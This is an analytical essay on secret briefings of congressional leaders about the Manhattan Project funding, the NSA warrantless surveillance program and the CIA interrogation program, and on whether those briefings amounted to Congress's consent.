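The War Department hid most of its requests for bomb funding under two budget headings, "Engineer Service, Army" and "Expediting Production." Groves later described the arrangement. The department told Rayburn in advance where it would put the money in the appropriations bill, and Rayburn passed this on to McCormack and Martin. The three then told a few Appropriations Committee members that they had discussed the matter with Stimson and Marshall, and instructed them to leave those items alone. Everyone else heard only very general reasons for the special treatment.

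Some members therefore knew that they were paying for something secret. Patterson wrote that he and Marshall had testified off the record to the House subcommittee on military appropriations. In such sessions, officials mentioned the project "in a general way" and said it was the reason the two headings were so large. Senator Millard Tydings recalled in 1947 that Marshall had once asked the Appropriations Committee for a billion dollars and requested that nobody ask what it was for. According to Tydings, the committee asked whether a billion would be enough. The story may have been embellished over time, but it is consistent with how most members behaved. They accepted their leaders' assurance that the work was secret and essential to the war, and they approved the money without protest.

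By February 1945 the project had spent $1.2 billion. Groves put total spending through the end of 1946 at $2.191 billion, out of about $2.3 billion allocated.

### Engel's objection and the visit to Oak Ridge

By early 1945, about 120,000 people were working at the project's sites, and members of Congress were hearing from constituents about waste and expensive housing. Patterson reported a "growing restlessness and impatience" among members who could get no official information.

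The most persistent congressman was Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee. In February 1945, about a year after officials had talked Engel out of visiting the project, Patterson asked another appropriations subcommittee for permission to move more army money into "Expediting Production." He told its members that the project was most secret, ordered by the president and vital to winning the war. He disclosed the $1.2 billion but declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee didn't object, but Engel was furious when he heard how little the department would say.

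On February 24 Patterson and Groves met Engel in the office of John Taber, a senior Republican on the committee. Taber and Representative Richard Wigglesworth also attended. Engel had written to Stimson about the project, and Patterson rebuked him for his indiscretion in dictating the letter to a stenographer. Patterson then assured the three members that excellent scientists and companies were behind the project. Groves knew the nature of the project, but Patterson told the members that he himself did not.

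Engel said it was his duty to find out what the War Department was spending public money on, and he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Taber and Wigglesworth, who were friendlier, suggested showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads, housing and industrial buildings. Engel indicated that this might be enough, although he also wanted to see the site in Tennessee. Patterson believed the breakdown would satisfy Engel "for the time being" and recommended it to Stimson. The House was due to debate the bill four days after the meeting.

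Stimson and Taber eventually persuaded Engel not to object on the House floor, in return for a promise that he could visit some of the project's outside installations. Groves described what was probably the same episode in *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, recorded in 1965, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Engel had threatened to give a speech about waste unless he could see Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site, and Stimson and Groves spent an afternoon composing a reply. When an assistant suggested different wording, Stimson lost his temper and ordered him out of the office. Groves thought the letter "worked beautifully."

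Engel got further than most of his colleagues because the department feared he could draw national attention to the plants with one speech on the House floor. He used that threat to ask about cost and waste, the only aspects of the project he knew enough to question.

His complaint also convinced Stimson and Groves that more members would soon want answers. Patterson had suggested that the leaders pick a small party of members "of outstanding discretion and reliability" to see the main plants. On April 10, Stimson and Groves went to Oak Ridge to prepare "for future trouble with Congressmen," as the National Counterintelligence Center quotes it. Roosevelt's death two days later delayed the members' visit, but Truman approved it. In May, five members of the House Appropriations Committee, chosen with Rayburn's help, spent two days at Oak Ridge with Groves as a guide: Chairman Clarence Cannon,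 George Mahon, Buell Snyder, Taber and Engel himself. They went home convinced that the government had spent the money well and ready to support the next year's request. No Senate delegation saw any of the plants until after Japan's surrender.

### What the leaders agreed to

Officials asked the leaders to help fund the bomb and keep it secret, and the leaders agreed. Neither Groves's account nor the National Counterintelligence Center's history records anyone asking them whether to use it, against whom, or what to do with atomic weapons after the war. Yet the Center's history lists the need to plan for the project's postwar administration among the reasons for telling Congress more in early 1944.

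Marshall described the bomb's possible role in winning the war, so the leaders must have expected the military to use it if it worked. But supporting its construction left open many questions about its use, such as whether to warn the enemy first. The leaders' silence on those questions was at most acquiescence.

Roosevelt discussed some of these questions with Winston Churchill. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), which uses the British code name for atomic work, records their agreement of September 19. They rejected a proposal to tell the world about the bomb with a view to international control, decided that the bomb might "perhaps, after mature consideration," be used against Japan, and agreed that British and American collaboration should continue after the war. Even Roosevelt's own advisers had no part in this. In his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush wrote that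 he was "much disturbed" to find that Roosevelt had negotiated postwar relations without the Americans who had studied the matter.

In 1945 Stimson relied on the Interim Committee for advice on atomic questions, including what laws to propose after the war. *The Manhattan Project* lists its members as scientists, officials, and James Byrnes, the future secretary of state. None of them was serving in Congress at the time.

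### Did the war justify it?

The case for secrecy was strong in 1944. The country was fighting a total war, and a German bomb might have decided it. An open debate in Congress could have shown Germany that the Americans thought such a bomb was possible and were spending heavily on it. Groves also applied his need-to-know rule to officials in the executive branch, so the project would have done well on the 1991 negotiators' test of whether secrecy there was as tight as it was toward Congress.

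The secrecy also mostly worked against Germany and Japan. Investigators found no evidence that either country spied on the project during the war. But American counterintelligence agents knew by February 1943, a year before Rayburn's briefing, that the Soviet Union was getting information from the Berkeley laboratory. It later got more from Chicago and Los Alamos, so Soviet officials knew far more about the bomb than most members of Congress did. Keeping Congress ignorant did nothing to stop these leaks, because they came from people working in the laboratories, though telling hundreds of politicians was unlikely to make the project safer.

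The argument from fear of a German bomb is much weaker by 1945. If that fear ended with the Alsos mission, it could not justify refusing to answer Engel the following February. Stimson went back to the House for help in dealing with Engel, but neither account records Stimson asking the leaders whether the country still needed the bomb without its original rationale.

Bush offered a different defense in his 1949 book *Modern Arms and Free Men*, which Pry quotes. He thought politicians succeed by learning whom to trust. Congress spent billions on the bomb because members trusted their leaders and the leaders trusted Stimson. This defense has some merit, because people can consent to let someone else decide, and members knew they were voting for a secret war project and chose to rely on their leaders' judgment.

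The objection is that members could not tell how much they were delegating. Letting someone else choose how to spend money for a general purpose does not mean agreeing to every choice they might make. Members who voted for "Expediting Production" could expect to be paying for factories or new weapons. They could not have known that one of those weapons would be thousands of times more powerful than any existing bomb, or that it would raise questions about war and diplomacy that would long outlast the fighting. Their votes made the spending lawful and showed a willingness to trust their leaders with a large secret, but it is hard to read those votes as agreement to build an atomic bomb.

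Most members of Congress learned what they had paid for when the president announced the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. The White House's *Official American Statements On The Atomic Bombing Of Hiroshima, August 6, 1945* (1945) put the bomb's power at more than 20,000 tons of TNT. Congress then took up postwar control as ordinary legislation. By October, according to *The Manhattan Project*, Groves and Bush were defending a bill at House hearings while many of the project's scientists complained about it. Voters could judge the leaders' decision to pay for the bomb about 18 months after the first briefing, which is quick for a secret of this size, but Congress did not get to debate atomic weapons until after the United States had used two of them.

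## The NSA's warrantless surveillance program, 2001–2007

After the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, to collect some Americans' international communications without a court order. Officials told a few congressional leaders about the secret program, which appeared to break a law Congress had already passed. In the 1944 briefings, by contrast, officials had asked congressional leaders for money, which Congress had the power to provide.

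The New York Times exposed the program in December 2005, and Bush defended it partly by pointing to the briefings. According to *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed of U.S. Intelligence*, a Congressional Research Service memo (Cumming, 2006), Bush said that officials had briefed congressional leaders more than a dozen times and that those leaders could have expressed approval or disapproval. Senator Jay Rockefeller and Representative Nancy Pelosi, who had both attended briefings, disputed that they had been given that opportunity.

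### What the NSA collected

Bush acknowledged only part of the program, in which the NSA intercepted communications into and out of the United States when it had a reasonable basis to conclude that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an affiliated group. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the inspectors general of five agencies, states that the same presidential order also authorized other intelligence activities, which remained classified. According to a leaked NSA document, the *Draft NSA IG Report* (ACLU, 2013), the agency collected the content of phone and internet communications as well as metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when. Bush renewed the order about every 45 days.

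The main legal problem was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA, which made it illegal for officials to conduct electronic surveillance except as a statute allowed. Surveillance for foreign intelligence inside the United States normally required an order from a special court. John Yoo, the only lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel who knew about the program, concluded that FISA did not apply to wartime operations. In his opinions, Yoo never mentioned FISA's provision on war, which allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares one. He also did not accurately describe some of the NSA's activities.

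Attorney General John Ashcroft certified the program as legal the day he learned of it. He complained to associates that the White House "just shoved it in front of me and told me to sign it," according to emptywheel's blog post *Jane Harman v Jello Jay Compare and Contrast* (2008). The White House refused his request to tell his deputy about the program.

### Who in Congress knew

The program was already running when White House officials and the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed the Gang of Four on October 25, 2001. Its members were then Pelosi and Porter Goss from the House and Bob Graham and Richard Shelby from the Senate.

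By the NSA's count, Hayden and his successor, Keith Alexander, gave about 49 briefings to members of Congress and their staff between then and January 2007, only 17 of them before the program became public. For the first two and a half years, the audience was even smaller than the Gang of Eight. The eight did not hear about the program together until March 10, 2004, according to emptywheel, which points out that the administration's own record contradicts Representative Jane Harman's account. Harman, the House committee's senior Democrat from 2003, had described the early briefings as going to all eight leaders.

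When Hayden received the first order, he explained it to 80 to 90 people in a conference room. They presumably needed to know because they had to run the program, but a group that large fits badly with the 1991 negotiators' expectation that secrecy inside the executive branch would be equally tight.

### A legal exception that did not fit

In a January letter to Bush, Harman (2006) argued that briefing only a few committee members had violated the National Security Act. The act requires the president to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, even when the information is classified. The Gang of Eight exception covers only covert action, and the surveillance program existed to acquire intelligence, so in Harman's view the full committees were entitled to briefings. She called the failure to brief them "a continuing violation."

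Cumming mostly agreed. He thought the program looked more like intelligence collection than covert action, in which case notifying only the Gang of Eight would appear to be inconsistent with the law. He saw a possible exception in the act's clause on protecting sensitive sources and methods. In 1980 the Senate Intelligence Committee had accepted that officials might, in "extremely rare circumstances," withhold "certain sensitive aspects" of a collection program. This is probably the administration's best legal argument, but it is weak because the administration hid the program's existence from most members of both intelligence committees for four years.

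Calling the program a covert action would not have helped much, because a finding cannot authorize breaking a statute, and critics thought the program broke FISA. Dennis Blair and Leon Panetta, President Barack Obama's nominees to run the intelligence community and the CIA, told the Senate in 2009 that the program had not been a covert action. The Federation of American Scientists, which follows government secrecy, noted that neither man had yet seen the classified record.

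A White House spokeswoman responded to Harman, "We believe that Congress was briefed appropriately," according to CBS News' *Key Dem*.

Harman had been attending briefings since 2003 but raised this only in 2006, partly because she was barred from taking notes, consulting lawyers or talking to colleagues, restrictions she complained about in the letter. She later told Fox News that she could discuss the program with others only because Bush had disclosed it publicly. A committee lawyer could have pointed out the legal problem in minutes, but for three years she believed she could not ask one.

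### Rockefeller's letter to Cheney

Rockefeller became the Senate committee's senior Democrat in January 2003 but did not hear about the program until July 17, according to a statement from his office that AMERICAblog's *Bush lied during his press conference* (2005) reprints. That day he wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney, who had attended the briefing. He wrote the letter by hand, presumably because nobody on his staff could see it.

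UPI (2005) quotes the opening of Rockefeller's letter to Cheney, which he wrote "to reiterate my concerns" about what they had discussed. Rockefeller said he was neither a technician nor an attorney. Because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt unable to fully evaluate the program, "much less endorse" it. He added that he could not resolve his concerns about security and privacy without independent legal or technical advice.

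Rockefeller also told Cheney that he was keeping a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope "to ensure that I have a record of this communication," according to NBC News' *A glimpse inside the supersecret world of intel*. The envelope stayed in the committee's secure offices for more than two years, until Bush acknowledged the program and Rockefeller released the letter.

Cheney does not seem to have answered. The journalist James Risen's book *State of War*, quoted by the digital rights group EFF, reports no evidence that Rockefeller received a response.

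Republicans thought the letter was self-serving. The Washington Times (2005) reported that Senator Pat Roberts, who chaired the committee, said he was "puzzled" by it and disputed that Rockefeller had deep concerns when officials briefed him. Cheney later dismissed it in a television interview as "a bit of a CYA letter," one written to protect its author from blame. The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A ‘CYA’* also quotes him as saying that everybody in the room had "signed up" to the program and that "Nobody objected."

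In July 2003, Rockefeller, one of the few members of Congress who knew about the program, told Cheney in writing that he did not endorse it and did not think he knew enough to judge it. Whatever Rockefeller said or didn't say in the briefings, nobody who had read that letter could honestly count his silence as consent. Cheney may be right about Rockefeller's motive, since a senator who seals a copy of his own letter in an envelope is clearly thinking about how he will look later, but the motive doesn't change what Rockefeller told him.

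The letter was also weak opposition. Rockefeller did not ask Cheney to stop the program, and he did not tell the rest of his committee about it. He later said the administration had prohibited him from telling them, although no statute clearly did.

### The meeting of March 10, 2004

Yoo left the Justice Department in 2003. Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, the lawyers who took over his work on the program, decided that his opinions could not support some of what the NSA was doing. Ashcroft and the new deputy attorney general, James Comey, agreed. On March 4, 2004, Ashcroft went into the hospital with severe pancreatitis, which left Comey in charge. Bush's order was due to expire on March 11, and Comey would not certify another unless the White House changed the program.

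At a White House meeting on March 9, Cheney suggested that Bush "may have to reauthorize without [the] blessing of DOJ," the Department of Justice, according to FBI Director Robert Mueller's notes. So the White House was already considering going ahead without the department when Bush told Cheney the next morning to call in the congressional leaders.

All eight came to the White House Situation Room that afternoon: Senators Bill Frist, Tom Daschle, Roberts and Rockefeller, and Representatives Dennis Hastert, Pelosi, Goss and Harman. Cheney ran the meeting, and Hayden explained the program. The White House invited nobody from the Justice Department, whose objections were the reason for the meeting. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, later said the purpose was to tell the leaders they needed to pass legislation, not to describe or settle the legal dispute.

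The most detailed account comes from notes that Gonzales wrote afterwards. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Joint IG Report on the PSP Annex Vol. III* (2009) summarizes what he recorded about the leaders' reactions:

- Roberts said that Comey "should be fired" if he would not certify the order.
- Harman suggested giving another branch of government a role, perhaps the FISA court.
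- Daschle thought it would be impossible to pass a new law without the matter "becoming very public."
- Rockefeller was worried about privacy, and officials told him about 39 steps the NSA followed to protect it.
- Pelosi was concerned about giving the president "total discretion" and wanted Congress to have to renew any new law periodically.

According to the notes, Andrew Card, Bush's chief of staff, asked whether anyone had reservations, and "no one spoke up raising an objection." Cheney then summed up by saying he was hearing that they should go forward for 30 to 45 days and see whether there was a legislative fix.

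### Was there a consensus?

Gonzales, by then attorney general, described the meeting to the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2007. He testified that the consensus among the leaders had been that "we should continue the activities, at least for now." Pelosi, Rockefeller and Daschle quickly issued statements denying any such consensus. Pelosi's office said she had made clear her "disagreement with what the White House was asking."

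The notes are not strong enough evidence to settle this. Gonzales did not write them during the meeting. He told investigators that Bush had directed him to make a record of it, and that he wrote the notes from memory within a few days, probably the following weekend. By then Bush had renewed the program without the Justice Department's approval and Gonzales had certified the new order, so he had a personal interest in showing that Congress's leaders had agreed.

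Gonzales also left a gap in his notes where he described Pelosi's comments. A day or so later, he filled it by writing that she had asked officials to tell Comey that "everyone is comfortable and the program should go forward." Pelosi's office said the opposite, and the line seems inconsistent with the concern about presidential discretion that Gonzales attributed to her in the same notes.

emptywheel's *Rationalizing the Hospital Visit* (2008) passes on a journalist's report that investigators were trying to find out whether Gonzales had created a false record to justify Bush's decision. The Justice Department's inspector general did not settle the matter. His office never tried to interview the leaders about the meeting, which it considered beyond the scope of its review.

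An NSA official told investigators that officials had handed out classified briefing materials at the meeting, and the investigators reviewed a copy. A four-page memo from the office of the director of national intelligence lists the meeting as a briefing on the part of the program that Bush had acknowledged, according to NBC News' *Memo refutes Gonzales’ surveillance testimony*. Gonzales had testified that the dispute concerned other activities. The inspectors general found that his testimony gave a false impression because one presidential order had authorized both sets of activities, but the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that he had not intended to mislead Congress.

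None of these records gives the leaders' side. The leaders had no notes of their own, and the only known detailed account was in a spiral notebook that belonged to the president's lawyer. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Regarding Allegations of Mishandling of Classified Documents* (2008) found that he had taken the highly classified notes home and kept them there without using his safe.

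Both sides may be partly right. Perhaps nobody answered Card's question, and the Democrats thought they had already made their reservations clear. Four of the five leaders whose comments are listed above were Democrats, and all four raised a concern or a difficulty.

### What the leaders could have agreed to

If Gonzales's notes are completely accurate, Card asked for objections, everyone understood the question, and answering it would not have been hard. Silence can count as agreement in those conditions, so his question came closer to a real request for consent than most briefings do.

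But the leaders could agree only to what they understood. The most important fact that afternoon was that the Justice Department thought part of the program had no legal basis. The leaders heard that Comey would not certify it, but nobody who shared his view was there to explain why. In January 2006, Rep. Jane Harman's office published a list of questions for the administration, including what concerns had led officials to reevaluate the program in 2004. She may have wanted the answer on the public record, but it's an odd question from someone who had attended an emergency meeting about those concerns, unless officials had told her very little.

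The leaders also had to rely on the program's managers to tell them how useful it was. Card warned them that it would be hard to explain another attack that the program could have stopped. The inspectors general later found that the program had some value but generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work, and that the CIA had no procedures for assessing its usefulness.

Even by Gonzales's account, the agreement was temporary. Cheney spoke of 30 to 45 days while they looked for a legislative fix. Bush's new order ran for eight weeks, until May 6, and both he and Card told Justice Department or FBI officials that the program would end then if Congress had not acted. Congress did not act, but the program continued until 2007 under a new legal opinion. The administration had a reason to continue it, since it had dropped or changed the activities Comey considered illegal,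 but it could no longer claim to be acting on what the leaders had agreed to in March.

### How officials used the meeting

Soon after the leaders left, Bush sent Gonzales and Card to Ashcroft's hospital room to get his signature. Gonzales later testified that it was important for Ashcroft to know "the views and recommendations of the congressional leadership." Comey, who had rushed to the hospital to stop them, recalled Gonzales saying they had arranged for Congress to fix the problem. Gonzales did not remember putting it that way. Ashcroft refused to sign and pointed out that Comey was the acting attorney general.

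Bush signed the new order the next morning anyway, with Gonzales's certification in place of the Justice Department's. The White House then asked Hayden whether the NSA would continue the program. Hayden told the Justice Department's inspector general that three things persuaded him: the members of Congress at the March 10 meeting had supported continuing without Comey, the department had approved the program for the previous two and a half years, and the NSA's own lawyers had advised him.

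So officials treated the leaders' apparent agreement as a partial substitute for legal approval, which eight members of Congress have no power to give. In a March 16 memo, Comey told Gonzales he thought some activities raised "serious issues" about notifying Congress, particularly because the president was claiming authority to override one of its acts.

The objections that changed the program came from inside the executive branch. Comey and Goldsmith drafted resignation letters, and Mueller wrote by hand that he would withdraw the FBI from the program. Comey and Mueller took their concerns to Bush on March 12. Five days later, Bush decided to modify some activities and end others that the Justice Department considered legally unsupported. He could not easily do without the leaders of the department and the FBI, whereas nobody in Congress had made him choose between the program and their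 cooperation.

### Could the leaders have done more?

Defenders of the briefings think the leaders are making excuses. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of their argument, a member who dislikes a program can object directly to the president or the congressional leadership, and can try to withhold its funding. Representative Peter Hoekstra, a Republican who later chaired the House committee, said he had once got a policy changed by complaining to Bush.

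This argument has some force. Hayden told investigators that nobody in Congress ever suggested in a briefing that the NSA should stop. He also insisted that he had not played down the program's scale. "They've got to know this is bigger than a bread box," he recalled saying, according to HuffPost's *Bush's Secret Spy Programs*. On March 10 the leaders learned that Comey, the acting head of the Justice Department, would not certify the program. Any of them could have refused to discuss it further until Comey came to explain his position. Refusing would have required no legal expertise and revealed nothing to the public.

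The other remedies were less useful than they sound. Rockefeller raised his concerns with the vice president and apparently got no reply. Cutting off the money would have meant persuading colleagues to vote against a program they had never heard of. It seems fair to blame the leaders for not pushing harder, but that failure doesn't amount to consent. It is closer to acquiescence, and even that is doubtful in Rockefeller's case.

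### Congress after the exposure

On December 17, 2005, the day Bush confirmed the program, six members of the House intelligence committee asked for a briefing for the whole committee. In a February statement, Harman (2006) said that Hayden had been ready to give one but Card had turned the request down, and that the White House was now changing course. Officials gave about 32 briefings in the 13 months after the program was exposed, nearly twice as many as in the previous four years.

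The Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Gonzales in public in February 2006 and again in July 2007. Its Republican chair, Arlen Specter, wanted further hearings on one of the surveillance programs and accused Cheney of trying to prevent them by calling other Republicans on the committee without telling him, according to The New York Sun's *Specter Letter Accuses Cheney Of Violating Surveillance Statute*.

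The administration obtained FISA court orders to cover the surveillance Bush had acknowledged, and let the last presidential order expire on February 1, 2007. Congress passed the temporary Protect America Act that August and replaced it in July 2008 with the FISA Amendments Act. The new law let the government intercept, inside the United States, the communications of foreigners it reasonably believed to be abroad. The inspectors general noted that this gave the government broader power over international communications than Bush had claimed in the part of the program he acknowledged.

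The 2008 vote gives defenders of the briefings some support. The leaders had let the program continue, and Congress approved something broader when it finally had the chance to vote, so the leaders may have judged correctly what their colleagues would accept. But the vote could authorize only surveillance under the new law. It is poor evidence that Congress would have approved the activities Bush dropped in 2004, which were still classified when members voted.

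The 2008 act also ordered the inspectors general to investigate. By the time they reported in July 2009, Frist, Daschle, Hastert and Goss had left Congress, so voters could no longer hold half of the eight to account at the polls. The Justice Department released a fuller version of its inspector general's findings only after The New York Times sued for it (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, *DOJ OIG Announces the Release of a Partially Declassified Version*).

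## The CIA's interrogation program, 2002–2009

On September 4, 2002, CIA officials briefed the two leaders of the House intelligence committee, Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi, on harsh new methods for questioning suspected terrorists. The dispute over this briefing was about whether officials had told Pelosi that the CIA was already using the methods. That was a more basic question than the one disputed after the surveillance briefings, which was whether congressional leaders had agreed to a program.

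The program grew out of a covert action memorandum that President George W. Bush signed on September 17, 2001. The memorandum let the CIA secretly capture and detain people who posed a serious threat, but it did not mention interrogation. The CIA later adopted what it called enhanced interrogation techniques (EITs), including slapping, slamming detainees against a wall, sleep deprivation, confinement in boxes, and waterboarding, which simulates drowning.

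The fullest account is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), for which committee staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records.

### What the CIA had already done

The CIA took the program's first detainee, Abu Zubaydah, into custody in March 2002. On August 1 the Justice Department approved ten interrogation techniques for use on him. Interrogators first waterboarded him on August 4 and used the techniques almost around the clock for most of the next three weeks. They kept him in a coffin-sized box for 266 hours and told him he would leave the site only in that box. During one waterboarding session he became "completely unresponsive, with bubbles rising through his open, full mouth," and needed medical help.

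By August 10 the interrogation team thought it "highly unlikely" that Abu Zubaydah had the information about attacks it wanted. Staff at the site also warned headquarters that they were approaching the legal limit. Jose Rodriguez, who ran the CIA's Counterterrorism Center, urged them to keep legal judgments out of writing because "such language is not helpful." Headquarters ordered the team to continue, and interrogators used the techniques until August 30, five days before Goss and Pelosi's briefing.

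Neither leader could have consented to what the CIA did to Abu Zubaydah in August, whatever officials said on September 4. At most, they could have agreed to the CIA using the techniques again.

### Two accounts of one briefing

Pelosi says she attended only one briefing on the techniques. The Office of Nancy Pelosi's *Pelosi Statement on Congressional Briefings on Enhanced Interrogation Techniques* (2009) repeats her 2007 account, in which officials described techniques "the Administration was considering using in the future" and told her that government lawyers had found them legal. At an April 2009 news conference, according to Raw Story's *CIA 68 lawmakers briefed torture techniques* (2010), she said nobody had told her at the time that the CIA was using waterboarding.

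Her spokesman made a stronger claim that May. Roll Call's *Pelosi Aide Reportedly Present at CIA Briefing* (2009) quotes him as saying that the briefers "said that waterboarding had not yet been used." If he was right, the briefers told two members of Congress something false, rather than just leaving something out.

In an opinion piece quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Leaders were told of CIA's methods*, Goss wrote that he was "slack-jawed" to read claims that members had not understood that the techniques "were to actually be employed" and that briefers had never mentioned waterboarding. He called this "a disturbing epidemic of amnesia."

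Goss's account contradicts Pelosi's less than it seems to. His phrase "were to actually be employed" describes a plan, and Pelosi also says she heard about a plan. In the passages quoted, Goss does not say that the briefers told them the CIA had already waterboarded someone. Emptywheel's blog post *WaPo Doubles Down on Conflict over Truth* (2009) argues that he was describing a series of briefings, most of which Pelosi did not attend. Both also had an interest in the matter, since Goss went on to run the CIA and Pelosi led a party whose members mostly hated the program.

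The CIA's later summary of the briefing supports Goss more clearly than his own words do. According to the summary, officials described the techniques "that had been employed" on Abu Zubaydah. If that is accurate, the officials must have described waterboarding, although the summary does not name it.

The documents closest to the event do not settle the matter. Most of the CIA's record of the briefing is still secret, but emptywheel's *Jose Rodriguez Briefed Pelosi and Goss in Deceptive Abu Zubaydah Briefing* (2010) identifies Rodriguez as the briefer. Two days later, a lawyer at his center edited a draft memo about the meeting. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the lawyer deleted a sentence reporting that the House attendees had "also questioned the legality of these techniques if other countries would use them." Rodriguez, who was blind-copied on the change, replied, "short and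 sweet."

The deleted sentence does not identify who asked the question, and it is compatible with both accounts. It matters more to the question of consent, because someone at the briefing raised a legal doubt and CIA officials removed it from the document meant to record what Congress thought.

Pelosi's critics still have a point. She said she was told that the administration was considering these techniques, and her spokesman said the briefers described them, so she could have objected then. No public record shows whether she did, unless the deleted question was hers.

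### The CIA's table and Graham's notebooks

The CIA gave Congress a table of its briefings in May 2009, the same year the House committee tried to take control of limited notification. The table, *Member Briefings on Enhanced Interrogation Techniques (EITs)* (2009), has 40 numbered entries, from the September 2002 briefing to March 2009.

CIA Director Leon Panetta called the agency's record of its congressional briefings "the most thorough information we have." But he cautioned in his cover letter, quoted in emptywheel's *Pelosi's Advisory on Abu Zubaydah and Torture* (2009), that the information came from the agency's past files, including memos and notes, and that the CIA could not vouch for all the details.

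The caution was justified. One entry lists Goss at a March 2005 briefing as a leader of the House committee, when he was running the CIA. Seven entries list the briefers' names as "Not Available." emptywheel's *The CIA's Comedy of Briefing List Errors* counted mistakes about at least seven briefings. According to NBC News' *More errors in CIA interrogation briefing list*, the CIA admitted one of three more apparent errors and stood by its version of the other two.

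The best-known correction to the CIA's briefing records came from Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2002. In the spring of 2009 he asked the CIA when it had briefed him on interrogation, and it gave him two dates in April 2002 and two in September. Graham had long logged his days in spiral notebooks, which showed no briefing on three of those dates. In an interview transcribed by Crooks and Liars (2009), he said that he told the CIA this and it agreed its records were wrong. The CIA's table lists only the remaining date, September 27.

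Graham's notebooks were good evidence of when he was briefed but not of what he heard. He was not allowed to take substantive notes at CIA briefings, so he wrote down only topics and times. Emptywheel's *Graham Corroborates Pelosi* (2009) quotes him as having no recollection of hearing about waterboarding or its use on Abu Zubaydah. He was recalling the briefing seven years later, but he had an excellent reputation for accuracy. The CIA has little evidence to contradict him, because its only record of the briefing is one paragraph confirming that it took place.

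The advocacy group Judicial Watch obtained CIA documents that mention Pelosi in connection with a briefing on April 24, 2002, about Abu Zubaydah's interrogation. The CIA first waterboarded him in August, so nobody could have told her in April that it had done so.

### What records survive

The CIA made no transcripts of its briefings for the committees' leaders. For the early ones, this is roughly what is left.

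| Briefing | Surviving record | What is still in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Sept. 4, 2002: Goss and Pelosi | A mostly redacted CIA record, and emails about the deleted sentence | Whether officials said the CIA had already used waterboarding |
| Sept. 27, 2002: Graham and Richard Shelby | One paragraph from the CIA, and Graham's log | Whether officials mentioned waterboarding at all |
| Feb. 4, 2003: Pat Roberts | A two-page CIA memo | Whether Roberts agreed that the CIA could destroy its interrogation videotapes |
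| Feb. 5, 2003: Goss and Jane Harman | Letters between Harman and the CIA that month | Very little |
| Sept. 4, 2003: Roberts and Jay Rockefeller | CIA talking points | What officials actually told them |

Transcripts would have helped, because existing ones have revealed CIA errors. In December 2007 the CIA claimed to have told the Senate Intelligence Committee at a 2006 hearing that it had destroyed the videotapes. The committee checked the transcript and found that CIA witnesses had testified that the agency did not videotape interrogations, and had not mentioned the old tapes or their destruction.

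The CIA could still be right about the September 4 meeting, despite its bad records. But members could not keep better records of their own because of the restrictions on notes and staff, and they could not call witnesses. The most useful witnesses would have been the staff at the detention site, some of whom had been close to tears in August. Graham later asked to have his aides visit interrogation sites and interview interrogators, and the CIA refused.

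The documents show that the CIA had waterboarded Abu Zubaydah before the briefing, that officials assured the leaders the techniques were legal, and that somebody questioned this. The evidence on whether Pelosi heard that the waterboarding had already begun consists of people's memories and a table that the CIA itself would not fully vouch for.

### Harman's letter

On February 5, 2003, officials briefed Goss and Harman, who had just replaced Pelosi as the House committee's senior Democrat. The officials told them that the CIA had videotaped Abu Zubaydah and planned to destroy the tapes once its inspector general finished an inquiry.

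Five days later Harman wrote to Scott Muller, the CIA's general counsel. The letter's text is in *Lawmaker Had Urged CIA in February 2003 Letter to Preserve Tape* (Office of Jane Harman, 2008). She accepted that lawyers had reviewed the techniques, but said that what she had heard "raises profound policy questions." She asked whether the president had approved the techniques and urged the CIA to keep the tapes, because they would be "the best proof that the written record is accurate" if anyone questioned it later.

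Muller met with the White House about how to respond, according to emptywheel's *CIA Met with White House about How to Respond* (2009). He replied politely on February 28 but disclosed little. He repeated that executive branch lawyers had found the techniques legal, as officials had told the committees' leaders the previous September. He declined to discuss policy, though he thought it "fair to assume" that the executive branch had dealt with it. He did not mention the president or the tapes.

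Pelosi later cited Muller's letter as support for her account of the September briefing. The letter is valuable because he wrote it years before the dispute, but it fits her account and the CIA's equally well, since officials could have said both that the techniques were legal and that they had used them.

Harman was right to ask about the president. CIA records indicate that the agency first briefed Bush on the specific techniques in April 2006, although he wrote in his memoir that he had approved them in 2002.

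Goss complained in 2009 about members who put their concerns in memos that they "quietly filed away." He wrote that they should have spoken up immediately to people like the briefers or the CIA director. Harman did almost exactly that when she wrote to one of the officials who had briefed her, and CBS News reported that a copy went to the director, George Tenet. She got no real answer, and her office says she never received the legal opinions she requested in later briefings.

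The letter was not a refusal, however. Harman asked the CIA to keep its tapes, not to stop waterboarding people.

In November 2005 the CIA destroyed the interrogation tapes, a day after the Senate voted down a proposal for an independent commission on the treatment of detainees. CIA lawyers had feared that such a commission would find the tapes. Harman's warning against destroying them did not become public until January 2008.

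### How long everyone else waited

Graham asked to send staff to the interrogation sites in late 2002, shortly before he was due to leave the committee. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Senate report says CIA repeatedly misled policymakers about interrogation program* (2014), the CIA's liaison to Congress wrote of wanting to "get off the hook on the cheap." The agency put off its next update until Graham had left. A CIA memo quoted in emptywheel's *Senator Bob Graham* (2010) suggests that Roberts, his successor, dropped the idea as soon as officials discouraged it.

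Rockefeller tried again in 2005 and called for a full investigation. A CIA official wrote that he was "convinced that we're hiding stuff from him" and that the agency was planning a detailed briefing to "shut Rockefeller up." The committee then declined to approve the investigation. Both the CIA and some members of Congress, who did not want to know more, were obstacles to oversight.

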